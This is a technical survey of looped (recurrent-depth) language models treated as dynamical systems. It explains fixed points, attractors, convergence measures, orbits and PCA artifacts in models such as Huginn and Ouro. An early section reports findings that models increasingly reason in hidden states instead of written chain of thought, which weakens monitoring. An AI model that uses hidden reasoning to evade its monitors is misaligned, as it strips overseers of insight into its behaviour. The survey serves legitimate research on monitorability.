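# Reasoning in language models as a dynamical system: fixed points, attractors and hidden-state trajectories

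## Hidden states, reasoning steps and the basic ideas of dynamical systems

A dynamical system is a state together with a rule that turns the state at one step into the state at the next. Planetary orbits and animal populations are common examples. A language model that works through a problem in several steps is another candidate, because each step produces a long list of numbers and the next step computes a new list from it. Mathematicians study whether such sequences settle, cycle, drift or grow without bound, and how much the starting point matters. Researchers can study the same questions in a model by measuring its internal activations. How meaningful the results are depends on whether a single rule produces each state from the one before it, and for several popular ways of defining the sequence, no single rule does.

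### What happens before a word appears

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer first adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, a step called attention, and then runs each vector through a small feed-forward network. A token's vector at a given point in this computation is its hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

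A fixed stack of layers limits how much computation a language model can do for one token. Written chain of thought gets around this limit because the model generates intermediate steps and processes them as input, spreading a hard problem over hundreds or thousands of passes. Usefully, people can read the steps too. Later tokens can attend to earlier hidden states layer by layer, but only the chosen token passes from the top of the stack back to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, that token carries at most 16 bits, while the final hidden state contains several thousand numbers.

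Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, called this constraint wasteful. One way to relax it is to skip the choice of token and feed a hidden vector straight back as the next input. Such a vector is a latent thought. Geiping and colleagues did something else: they looped the layers themselves. Their model, Huginn, has two layers that embed the text (the prelude), four in the middle (the core) and two that turn the result into a prediction (the coda). The core runs as many times as the user likes before the coda produces a token. In symbols:

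e = P(x), s₀ = random noise, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to r, p = C(sᵣ)

Here x is the text, P the prelude, R the core, C the coda, s the hidden state and p the vector of output probabilities. The core receives the embedded text e again on every pass, which is called input injection. With 32 passes through the core, the eight physical layers perform 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation. A transformer built this way is called a looped or recurrent-depth language model.

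### Reasoning that leaves no text

Monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought works only if the reasoning is written there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before their release, announced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. In one test, models solved mathematics problems without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student up to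 about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long the models ran.

At OpenAI, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought as their base model gets better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help. One such change, looping, has had most of the public attention. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI had used looping for part of Astra, days after The Information broke the story. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited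 the looping so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, expected monitoring to get harder anyway, for reasons that do not depend on architecture.

Pachocki also said that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which leaves room for only modest looping. His statement appears in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation, with an introduction, of an essay by the technical writer Sebastian Raschka. Raschka attributes Astra's short chains of thought to a stronger model making fewer mistakes and backtracking less. This plausibly explains the length of the written reasoning, but it does not show that loops are irrelevant to problems solved without any, and the OpenAI study counts architecture among the causes. Either way, computation that produces no text still produces hidden states,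 which anyone with access to the model's internals can record.

### Two maps in one variable

The update map is the rule that takes the state at one step to the state at the next, and the trajectory is the sequence of states. Almost every idea needed later appears even when the state is a single number.

Starting from 0, repeated application of the map x → 0.5x + 1 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375. These values approach 2, and each step halves the remaining distance. The map sends 2 to itself, so 2 is a fixed point, a state that the update map leaves unchanged. It is also an attractor, meaning that nearby trajectories approach it and then stay near it. With this map, distant trajectories approach 2 as well. A start at 10 gives 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and a start at minus one million also leads towards 2. The set of starting states whose trajectories approach a given attractor is its basin of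 attraction, and the basin of 2 is the entire number line.

This behavior depends on the slope, 0.5. With a slope of 1, the map x → x + 1 has no fixed point, and the state increases by 1 at every step. The map x → 2x + 1 has a fixed point at −1, but a start at 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and the sequence diverges. With x → −x + 1, a start at 0 gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a cycle of period two.

In a real model nobody knows the fixed point in advance, so researchers measure how far one more application of the map moves the state. This distance is called the fixed-point residual, ‖f(z) − z‖ for a state z and map f. For x → 0.5x + 1, whose fixed point is 2, the residual at 1.75 is 0.125, half the true distance to the fixed point. For x → 0.99x + 1, whose fixed point is 100, the true distance is a hundred times the residual. A small residual can mean that the state is close to the fixed point, or that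 it is far away and moving slowly.

The constant 1 in x → 0.5x + 1 acts like an injected input. If it is replaced with e, the fixed point becomes 2e, so the result depends on the input and not on where the sequence started. Without e, x → 0.5x converges to 0 whatever the input was. Geiping and colleagues make a general version of this argument for injecting the text on every pass. Their example is gradient descent, which has to use the data at every step to minimise a function of that data.

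A loop with no injected input can still retain information about its starting state if it has more than one attractor. The map x → x + 0.5(x − x³) leaves x unchanged where x = x³, at −1, 0 and 1. Its slope is 1.5 − 1.5x², which is 0 at both −1 and 1, and 1.5 at 0. So −1 and 1 attract, while 0 repels. A state at exactly 0 stays there, but any small perturbation moves it away. Starting from 0.1, the values are 0.150, 0.223, 0.328, 0.475, 0.659, 0.845, 0.966, 0.998. Starting from −0.1, they are the same with a minus sign. For starting values between −1 and 1, zero is the boundary between the two basins, so the state the loop converges to depends only on the sign of the starting value.

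(That description holds for starts between about −1.73 and 1.73. Further out the basins break into pieces: 2 lands on −1 in a single step, √5 flips between √5 and −√5 forever, and 3 diverges. If a cubic in one variable can do this, tidy basins in 4,096 dimensions should not be anyone's default assumption.)

Suppose that 1 stands for the correct answer to a puzzle. The trajectory from −0.1 converges as quickly as the one from 0.1, and its residual falls as close to zero, but it converges to the wrong answer. A fixed point whose decoded answer is wrong is called a spurious fixed point, and it can't be detected from the residual alone. A low residual also doesn't prove that the state is settling. At x = 0.001 the residual is only 0.0005, but the state is moving away from 0.

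### From slopes to matrices

A hidden state has thousands of components, and a change in one of them can affect all the others at the next step. The slope is therefore replaced by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the update map. Each entry gives the effect of one current component on one component at the next step, and together the entries determine how a small change in the state carries over. The Jacobian's eigenvectors are directions that it only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it does so. The usual stability test checks each of these directions separately. Small disturbances along an eigenvector shrink if the eigenvalue's absolute value is below 1, grow if it is above 1, and roughly persist if it is close to 1. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* applies this test to small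 trained networks.

The spectral radius is the largest of these absolute values. If the Jacobian at a fixed point has spectral radius below 1, the fixed point attracts nearby states in the long run, but a disturbance can grow before it shrinks. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, yet it turns the disturbance (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), then (10, 0.25), then (7.5, 0.125). The disturbance grows about tenfold before it dies away, so a model that runs for only four loops may stop while the disturbance is still large.

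Some trajectories stay bounded without reaching a fixed point. They can be characterized by the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate or approach each other. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) approximates the gap after t steps as the initial gap multiplied by e^(λt), where λ is the largest exponent. For x → 0.5x + 1, every gap halves at each step, so λ = ln 0.5, or about −0.69. A positive λ in a bounded system is the classic sign of chaos.

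### What counts as a step

To apply these ideas to a language model, we first have to choose what counts as one time step. Researchers have used loops, layers, latent thoughts, tokens and sentences, and the mathematics fits some of these much better than others.

A looped model fits the definition of a dynamical system exactly. In the formula sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), the weights of R never change and e stays fixed while the model works on one token, so the model applies a single map repeatedly, like x → 0.5x + 1. Fixed points, basins and Jacobians therefore have their textbook meanings. The state is the whole table of hidden states, with one row per token of text, because attention lets the rows affect each other. A plot of one token's path shows only part of that state. The map is specific to one text, since adding a token changes e and so changes the map. The exact fit also depends on R not receiving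 the loop number as an input. Geiping and colleagues tried adding that input, which makes R a different map on each pass, and the resulting models could not extrapolate.

A looped block usually contains several layers, and the state can change from layer to layer even when the block's output is the same on every pass. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that when the whole block is at a fixed point, the state after each layer also stays the same from one pass to the next. Suppose the block is layer A followed by layer B, with B(A(x)) = x, and let y = A(x) be the state between them. Then A(B(y)) = A(B(A(x))) = A(x) = y, so y also repeats on every pass, but x and y need not be equal. For example, if A adds 3 and B halves the result and subtracts 0.5, the block maps x to 0.5x + 1, which has its fixed point at 2. The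 state between the layers is then 5, so recording the state after every layer gives 2, 5, 2, 5. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point, in which each layer has its own unchanging state and the block repeats one closed path. It differs from a true cycle, in which the output of the whole block takes several passes to repeat.

Layers are the oldest choice of time axis for ordinary transformers, but they fit the idea of a dynamical system only loosely. Each layer has its own weights, so the map changes at every step (it is non-autonomous), and the number of steps is limited to the number of layers, for example 32. Layer 6 may move a state a long way even if layer 5 leaves it unchanged. The term "attractor" is therefore descriptive here. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, describe attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Pandey, Singh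 and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, place it in the middle to late layers of three smaller models, but they use a different criterion, the clustering of related prompts. Paths through the layers can still have geometric structure. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, found that paths through GPT-2 medium stay close to a curved surface of about 256 dimensions in a space of 1,024.

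Latent thoughts are an intermediate case. The same network computes each one from the last without choosing a token in between, so the steps are differentiable. But the model usually also attends to the question and all earlier latent thoughts. Two runs with the same current vector but different pasts can therefore continue differently, so the vector is only part of the state. The sequences also tend to be short, and a few steps are weak evidence of where a system ends up.

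Token generation has the same memory problem on a larger scale, because the context grows with every token. Jaca and colleagues treat a whole window of past hidden states as the state, which gives a proper update map, and then follow the newest token's vector through it. The choice of token is a further obstacle. If x → 0.5x + 1 includes a rounding step, a small change in x either vanishes or becomes a jump of one unit. Choosing the most probable token does much the same to a small change in the hidden state, and a Jacobian that ignores the choice misses both effects. If the model samples its tokens at random, there is no deterministic map.

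Sentences fit the mathematical definition of a dynamical system even less well. A researcher summarizes each sentence of written reasoning as one vector, but nothing inside the language model maps one such vector to the next, so the researcher fits an update map to the data afterwards. A common form is the switching linear dynamical system (SLDS), in which the state follows one of several linear rules and a hidden label, the regime, determines which rule is active. The fixed points of a fitted rule are properties of the fit. They may be useful for understanding the language model, but only to the extent that the fit predicts what the model does.

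### Earlier work, and the models to come

The method is older than the transformer. Recurrent neural networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a single state from step to step, so when the input is held constant, they apply the same map to that state repeatedly. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) studied networks of this kind that worked but that nobody understood. They hypothesized that one can learn how such a network computes from its fixed points, both stable and unstable, and the linear behaviour around them.

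*Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference* uses a typical procedure for finding fixed points. It holds the input constant, uses gradient descent to search for states where the squared residual is close to zero, and then computes the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each state found. This kind of search can find repelling fixed points, which no trajectory would settle on. It also finds slow points, where the state changes slowly without quite stopping.

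Linearizing around fixed points and slow points has known weaknesses. *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics* argues that the threshold for a slow point is subjective, that a linear approximation is not valid around a slow point, and that around a fixed point it holds only in a region with no second isolated fixed point. For example, 1 and −1 are both fixed points of the map x → x + 0.5(x − x³), but the slope at 1 does not reveal the fixed point at −1.

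Earlier work used fixed points to analyse networks. In 2019 Bai and colleagues used them to design deep equilibrium models, which solve for a fixed point directly instead of looping towards it. Most of the later evidence comes from eight systems, two of which, HRM and TRM, solve puzzles and are not language models.

- Huginn: the looped model of Geiping and colleagues, with 3.5 billion parameters, input injection and a random starting state.
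- Ouro: a looped model from ByteDance, trained with loops from the start and without input injection; the version that Blayney and colleagues studied has 1.4 billion parameters.
- Retrofitted Llama: an ordinary Llama model whose middle layers McLeish and colleagues converted into a loop with input injection.
- Parcae: a looped model by Prairie and colleagues with input injection and a constraint meant to keep the loop stable, at 770 million parameters in the version studied.
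- HRM (Hierarchical Reasoning Model): a small network for Sudoku, mazes and similar puzzles, with a fast and a slow recurrent module.
- TRM (Tiny Recursive Model): a simpler successor to HRM, in which one very small network repeatedly revises its working state and its answer.
- COCONUT (Chain of Continuous Thought): a training method in which the model's last hidden state becomes its next input, as a latent thought.
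- CODI: a method that trains a model to do in a few latent thoughts what it would otherwise do in a written chain, by distilling the written version into the latent one.

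## How convergence is measured, and which looped language models converge

A looped language model applies the same map on every pass, so its hidden state may settle as the loops continue. Convergence is defined over infinitely many loops, but an experiment covers perhaps 128. Researchers therefore rely on a handful of measures, each of which can make a moving state look settled. These measures can disagree about real models. Ouro seems to converge like the other models when judged by how far its hidden state moves on each loop, but it does not converge when judged by the state's distance from a late state.

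### Shrinking steps

The fixed-point residual comes free with a looped model, because the next loop is one more application of the map. The residual is simply the length of the next step:

‖R(e, sᵢ) − sᵢ‖ = ‖sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ‖

Small steps can occur in a trajectory that converges slowly, like that of x → 0.99x + 1, but they can also occur in one that never converges. The steps of the sequence log t (natural logarithm) are about 1/t, so they shrink towards zero, yet the sequence grows without bound. At t = 1,000 the step is about 0.001 and the value is 6.9. At t = 1,000,000 the step is about a millionth and the value is 13.8. Applying the same map, x → log(1 + eˣ), at every step generates this sequence, because the map sends log t to log(t + 1), and the map has no fixed point.

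The rate at which the steps shrink is more informative than their size. If each step is at most q times as long as the one before, with q below 1, the remaining distance to the limit is at most q/(1 − q) times the last step. For x → 0.5x + 1, q is 0.5, so the remaining distance equals the last step. For log t, the ratio of successive steps approaches 1, so no such bound exists. A residual that falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale is therefore good evidence of convergence, while one that flattens out is not.

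A few loops aren't enough to show whether a model is converging or drifting without limit in ever smaller steps. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) finds that keys and values, the vectors through which attention matches tokens and passes information between them, change less with each loop, both over 32 loops of Huginn and over the 4 loops of Ouro. It describes this as movement towards a fixed point. That may be right for Huginn, but four loops don't establish it for Ouro, because the first four steps of log t also shrink (0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22) and log t grows without limit.

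Steps can also level off at a small length while the state keeps circling. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, trained a GPT-2-sized model with three looped sections and found that the steps became small within 5 to 10 loops but kept changing direction. They warn that a threshold on step length can wrongly count such a state as settled if it is set above the length at which the steps level off. A suitable threshold also depends on the scale of the hidden state, since doubling every number in the state doubles the step length.

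Rounding can also make the residual exactly zero for a map that has no fixed point. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with roughly two to three significant digits. If the map x → log(1 + eˣ) is iterated and each result is stored in that format, the values stop increasing a little above 4 because the next increment is too small to register.

### Dividing by the size of the state

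One remedy for the dependence on units is to divide each step by the length of the state, which gives the relative change:

ρᵢ = ‖sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁‖ / ‖sᵢ₋₁‖

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as converged once its relative change falls below 2% and stays there for every later loop observed. Requiring the change to stay below 2% is a sensible guard against a brief dip, but a state that keeps growing can still meet the criterion. Starting from 0, the map x → x + 1 changes the state by 1 on every loop, but the relative change is below 2% from loop 52 onwards.

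Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, has the same weakness in a purer form:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. For example, a state with two components might start at (0, 1) and move one unit to the right on every loop. After 10 loops it is at (10, 1) and after 11 it is at (11, 1). The cosine similarity between those two states is 0.99996, although the state is still moving one unit per loop.

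Blayney and colleagues found high cosine similarity without convergence in a randomly initialised 12-layer model that had no input injection and normalised only the inputs to attention and to the feed-forward network. Nothing limited the size of the state, so its norm grew without bound and each new update became tiny by comparison. They call the resulting high similarity to a late state pathological.

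Trained models can do it too, and Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, explain how. They trained looped transformers with 44 and 129 million parameters for four loops, with no normalisation between loops. Before decoding, the models rescale the state to a standard size, so the training loss barely registers how long the state is. The loop does carry that length forward. Write the state as su, where s is its size and u its direction. One loop then gives

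F(su) = su + b(u)

where the update b depends only on the direction. When s is large, the size changes by a roughly constant amount per loop, and the direction turns by an amount proportional to 1/s. With a loss after every loop, the average norm after the fourth loop reached 39,207 in the smaller model and 56,051 in the larger. In longer runs of 30 loops the growth continued at a steady rate.

A model whose hidden state keeps growing in length would pass almost any convergence test that ignores length. Cosine similarity between successive states approaches 1, relative change approaches 0 and the decoded prediction hardly changes. But the state never reaches a fixed point, and even its direction may not converge. If the length s grows steadily and each loop turns the state by an angle proportional to 1/s, the total turning after t loops can grow like log t, which has no bound. The growth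 has little effect on predictions, however. When Sharma and Vu rescaled each token's state to its size after the first loop, the loss changed by at most 0.0055.

### A late state, or the output, as the yardstick

To measure convergence in Huginn, Geiping and colleagues ran the model for 128 loops, treated the last state as an approximate limit s*, and plotted ‖sᵢ − s*‖ for every earlier loop. This distance can reveal drift that is too slow to notice from the size of each step, because it measures the net movement over all the remaining loops.

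The distance to a late reference state always reaches zero at the reference, even if the sequence does not converge. For log t with a reference at t = 128, the distance is 4.85 at the start, 0.69 at loop 64 and 0 at loop 128. Convergence therefore has to be judged by how early the distance falls. For x → 0.5x + 1, starting from 0, the distance is about 0.002 by loop 10 and negligible long before the end. Moving the reference is an easy way to check for convergence. If loop 256 replaces loop 128, the curve stays the same for a converged trajectory, but the distance at loop 64 doubles for log t.

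All of these measures concern the hidden state. A user of the model sees only its predictions, and one can measure how much those change from loop to loop. The usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output distributions after successive loops:

KL(pᵢ ‖ pᵢ₋₁) = Σ pᵢ(v) log [pᵢ(v) / pᵢ₋₁(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are identical. Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop looping when this value fell below 5 × 10⁻⁴.

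*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) studies a 57-million-parameter model built like Huginn. The model's loss stayed flat from 8 loops to 32, which could mean that the computation had finished or that the loop was running without effect. To distinguish the two, Logan measured the KL divergence and the length of the state's steps, and both decayed smoothly towards zero. The divergence fell from 0.39 at loop 2 to 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ at loop 8 and 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ at loop 16, a drop of about 64-fold between loops 8 and 16. If the steps shrank only like those of log t, they would halve between those loops, and the divergence would fall about fourfold, because it scales roughly with the square of a small change. The model converges much faster than that, but the result comes from one small model and a single training run.

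Ouro's predictions settle even though its hidden state does not converge, so convergence can't be judged from the output alone. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) decodes Ouro's state at the end of each loop and finds that the prediction has mostly settled by loop 3, although the timing depends on the task. For 47 + 38, the state decodes to "eighty" from loop 2, but the full answer settles only in loop 4.

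### Four models over 128 loops

The most useful comparison comes from Blayney and colleagues, who put four looped language models through the same test. They took 256 random questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and ran each model for 128 loops. For every layer l in the looped block and every loop r, they then computed the distance to that layer's own state at loop 128:

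‖hₗ,ᵣ − hₗ,₁₂₈‖

| Model | Layers in the loop | Loops in training | 128 loops as a multiple of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | 4 | settles quickly |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | 4 | settles quickly |
| Parcae (770 million parameters) | 6 | 8 | 16 | settles quickly |
| Ouro (1.4 billion parameters) | 24 | 4 | 32 | keeps drifting |

Blayney and colleagues also plotted the successive steps ‖hₗ,ᵣ − hₗ,ᵣ₋₁‖, and by that measure Ouro looks much closer to converging. Its steps keep decreasing to a low level, even though its state never reaches a fixed point. This is the log t problem in a real model, except that the state can't grow forever, because Ouro normalises it after every loop. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) confirmed this normalisation in *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* by counting calls to the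 normalisation module. A bounded state can still drift with ever smaller steps. For example, a point on a circle whose angle is log t keeps going round, more and more slowly, and never settles.

The test runs Ouro for 128 loops, far more than the 4 ByteDance trained it for or than anyone would normally use. But running a model far beyond its training range does not by itself make its state drift, since Parcae settles at 16 times its usual number of loops. The more likely causes are architectural, especially input injection and normalisation. There is also evidence that Ouro does not reach a fixed point within its normal range. At a fixed point, every loop produces the same keys and values, so a model could keep only those from the last loop and use them throughout. Huang and colleagues report that this substitution barely changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, while Ouro's collapses at four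 loops. The substitution is harsher on Ouro, whose state has only four loops in which to settle, but the collapse still shows that the differences between Ouro's loops substantially affect its output.

Drift does not always ruin a model quickly. Viakhirev and colleagues tested the larger Ouro model, which has 2.6 billion parameters, on Boolean circuits with two possible answers, where guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy peaked at 0.642 after the usual 4 loops and was still 0.583 after 32, so the model lost only about two fifths of its advantage over guessing at eight times the usual depth.

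The four-model result has two limits. Blayney and colleagues describe their GSM8K inputs as each question followed by its reference solution, so the models read correct solutions and did not have to produce them. Rapid convergence on such text does not show whether a model would have solved the problem. The plotted distances are also averages, so a few tokens whose hidden states kept moving would hardly affect them.

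Later papers have sometimes simplified the finding. *Solve the Loop* (2026), which proposes models that iterate until the residual is small, cites Blayney and colleagues for the claim that the trajectory eventually reaches a fixed point for the vast majority of tokens. Blayney and colleagues counted tokens in Huginn and the retrofitted Llama but not in Ouro, so their count does not support extending the claim to looped language models in general.

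### A fixed point for every layer

Blayney and colleagues compared each layer's state with the same layer's state on a late pass, because different layers can have different states even after the block has settled. The argument for cyclic fixed points in a two-layer block extends to a block of any length by adding one layer at a time. The argument also holds when the input is injected, because the injected input is the same on every pass.

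No real model reaches its fixed point exactly, but because the layers are continuous, if the states entering the first layer approach a limit over many loops, so do the states leaving each layer in the block. The states therefore settle into one closed path through the block. Blayney and colleagues fed a short greeting to the retrofitted Llama and plotted the last token's state after each layer, and the paths from successive loops came to overlap.

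Attention has to settle along with the states. A layer computes its attention pattern, the table of how much each token draws on each other token, from the states that enter it. Let X be those states, with one row per token, and let M be the product of the layer's query and key weights, which are the same on every loop. The pattern is

S(X) = softmax(X M Xᵀ / √d)

where d is the dimension of the queries and keys, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If X changes by Δ from loop t − 1 to loop t, the product in the middle changes by

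Xₜ M Xₜᵀ − Xₜ₋₁ M Xₜ₋₁ᵀ = Δ M Xₜᵀ + Xₜ₋₁ M Δᵀ

The normalisation before attention keeps the size of each state at or below some bound B. Let κ be the size of M. Each term on the right is then at most Bκ‖Δ‖. The output of softmax changes by at most half as much as its input, so the attention pattern changes by at most (Bκ/√d)‖Δ‖ and stops changing when the states do. Each layer can keep a different pattern, just as it keeps a different state.

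To check this, Blayney and colleagues compared the attention patterns of every pair of layer executions over eight loops. In the models that converge, a layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern on other loops, which produced diagonal stripes in the comparison. Ouro also showed these stripes, because the inequality limits the change from one loop to the next and Ouro's steps are small. Small changes can still accumulate, and over more loops Ouro's attention patterns did drift away from where they began.

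### Orbits, sliders and the random-walk artifact

Huginn's state settles quickly on average, but Geiping and colleagues found that it does not settle for some tokens. One question asked how many dozens of eggs Claire uses in four weeks if she makes a 3 egg omelet every morning. On the token "3", the state fell into an orbit, circling through a set of states. Tokens such as "makes" and "thinks" often orbited too. In a question about Goethe's *Faust*, ordinary tokens converged without orbiting.

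Geiping and colleagues saw a third kind of behaviour in a prompt whose writer had been "wronged" at school and wanted help building a bomb. On the token "wrong", the state drifted steadily in one direction. They call this a slider and suggest that the model could use it to count loops, but they don't test the idea. On "school", the distance to the state at loop 128 rose and fell instead of shrinking steadily.

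The evidence for these shapes came largely from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, so that one can plot thousands of dimensions as two. Such plots deserve suspicion, for a reason that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out. They studied a random walk, in which every step is independent noise, and proved that PCA turns it into a smooth curve. When a walk has n steps and many more dimensions than steps, its position along the k-th principal component at step t is proportional to

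cos(πkt / n)

Plotting the first principal component of a random walk against the second gives an arc of a parabola. Higher components give more elaborate loops, known as Lissajous curves. Component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second, so the plot seems to capture most of the walk's movement. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. If the walk has a constant drift, the first component lines up with the drift and the others still look like those of a random walk.

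Huginn's states have 5,280 dimensions and a run has about a hundred steps. With so many dimensions and so few steps, PCA can make a random walk look like a smooth curve, so a smooth arc in a PCA plot of a looped model is weak evidence of structure. The orbits are stronger evidence. The leading components of a random walk complete only one or two half-waves over the whole walk, so they can't produce a path that goes round the same ring many times. Geiping and colleagues also fitted their components to all the tokens of a sequence together, whereas the theorem about random walks concerns a single trajectory.

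Measuring angles in the full space avoids the problem. Consecutive steps of a high-dimensional random walk are almost perpendicular, so the cosine between them is near 0. Pappone and colleagues found cosines of about 0.5 to 0.65 late in training in their looped GPT-2-sized model. Each step therefore turns roughly 50 to 60 degrees from the previous one, compared with 0 degrees for a straight line and about 90 for a random walk.

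### Different starts, same result

Huginn starts from random noise, so it can be tested from different starting states, which Ouro's design does not allow. Geiping and colleagues ran it on the same text from up to five starting states and plotted the trajectories for selected tokens. For each token, all the trajectories quickly reached the same fixed point or orbit, a property called path independence. This is the best reply to the random-walk objection, since independent random walks would not keep reaching the same orbit.

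The plots support a large shared basin of attraction for the tokens shown, but five random starting states do not rule out other basins. If one starting state in ten led somewhere else, five random draws would miss every such state 59% of the time. The draws also differ little in their distance from the origin, because random vectors of this kind in 5,280 dimensions nearly all lie about equally far from it.

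Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, devised a stronger test for earlier networks. Their Asymptotic Alignment score compares the directions of the fixed points that a network reaches from different starting states on the same input, with 1 as the maximum. They then used an optimiser to search for starting states that would lead to a different fixed point. The search failed in networks with high scores and succeeded easily in those with low scores. Such a search is much better than random draws at finding a small basin. The score depends only on direction, so two fixed points that differ only in length would still score 1.

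Path independence is a weaker property for an orbit than for a fixed point, because two runs can follow the same orbit and be at different points on it after 32 loops. If the decoded prediction varies around the orbit, the answer could still depend on the starting noise.

### How rare the exceptions are

Geiping and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so their work doesn't show how common orbits and sliders are. Blayney and colleagues counted them in the GSM8K test set. For every token, they computed the cosine similarity between the state after each of 128 loops and the final state. Their algorithm labels a token a fixed point if at least 90% of these similarities are 0.95 or higher. Otherwise, it removes any linear trend and labels the token an orbit if the similarity oscillates by at least 0.05 from peak to trough, with at least two full cycles. If the token isn't an orbit either,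 the algorithm labels it a slider if the similarity rises steadily by at least 0.05 over the run, and unknown if it doesn't.

Without a system prompt, about 0.02% of tokens in Huginn did not reach a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14%, nearly all of it orbits, with the long prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, which describes Huginn as a thoughtful assistant. Padding of the same length gave 0.05%, so length alone does not explain the increase. At least one token did not reach a fixed point in 2.8% of questions with the long prompt and 0.8% without it. In the retrofitted Llama, the share of tokens that did not reach a fixed point rounded to zero under every prompt.

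Blayney and colleagues caution that the absolute numbers vary a good deal with the thresholds, which they chose by looking at trajectories. Across settings, exceptions remained rare and the long prompt made them more frequent. The order of the algorithm's tests also matters. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so a state that circles forever within that angle of its final position still counts as a fixed point. The count therefore shows that wide orbits are rare, but not how common narrow ones are. A slowly converging token can also be mistaken for a slider.

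Narrow orbits may exist. For the same token, the algorithm often labels one layer of the block an orbit and another a fixed point, but if the whole block were exactly at rest after one layer, it would be at rest after all of them. The mixed labels may mean that an orbit is wide enough to detect after some layers but not others, although a token can also pick up movement from its neighbours through attention.

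The two papers' findings are compatible. Huginn's state can orbit, and does so on tokens that look important, such as the key number in a problem. But wide orbits appear in only 2.5% of questions, even under the prompt that produces them most often, so they can't be the usual way Huginn handles arithmetic. For nearly all tokens in Huginn and the retrofitted Llama, the state comes close to a single point and stays near it.

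## Tokens settle at different depths, and when to stop looping

Tokens in the same sentence can settle after quite different numbers of loops, which an average over tokens hides. Every loop uses computation, so a model could save some by no longer looping tokens that have settled. But a stopping rule can use only the loops so far, and identifying when a token settled requires seeing later loops too.

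### Settled for good

Huang and colleagues turn their 2% limit on the relative change ρ into a convergence depth for each token. For a run of R loops,

convergence depth = the smallest r for which ρᵣ, ρᵣ₊₁, …, ρ_R are all below 2%

Huang and colleagues set R to 32. Suppose the changes on six successive loops are 30%, 1.5%, 8%, 3%, 1.2% and 0.6%. The change falls below 2% on loop 2 but rises to 8% on loop 3. It stays below 2% only from loop 5 onward, so the convergence depth is 5. Running more loops can raise this depth but not lower it. The condition is weakest at the end of the run, where a single small change would satisfy it, so they also required at least four small changes in a row before the run ended.

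Huang and colleagues ran this test on a 100-million-parameter version of Huginn, trained with an average of five loops, rather than on the released model. All but two of the 13,709 token positions they examined met the criterion.

The order in which tokens settled was only weakly related to their position in the text, even though each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Some later tokens settled before earlier ones, and the rank correlation between position and convergence depth was 0.14, ranging from −0.10 to 0.47 across the eight text samples. This is possible because a token counts as settled under a 2% threshold. A token that draws on an earlier one that is still changing can't be completely still itself, but the earlier token's influence may be too small to keep it above the threshold.

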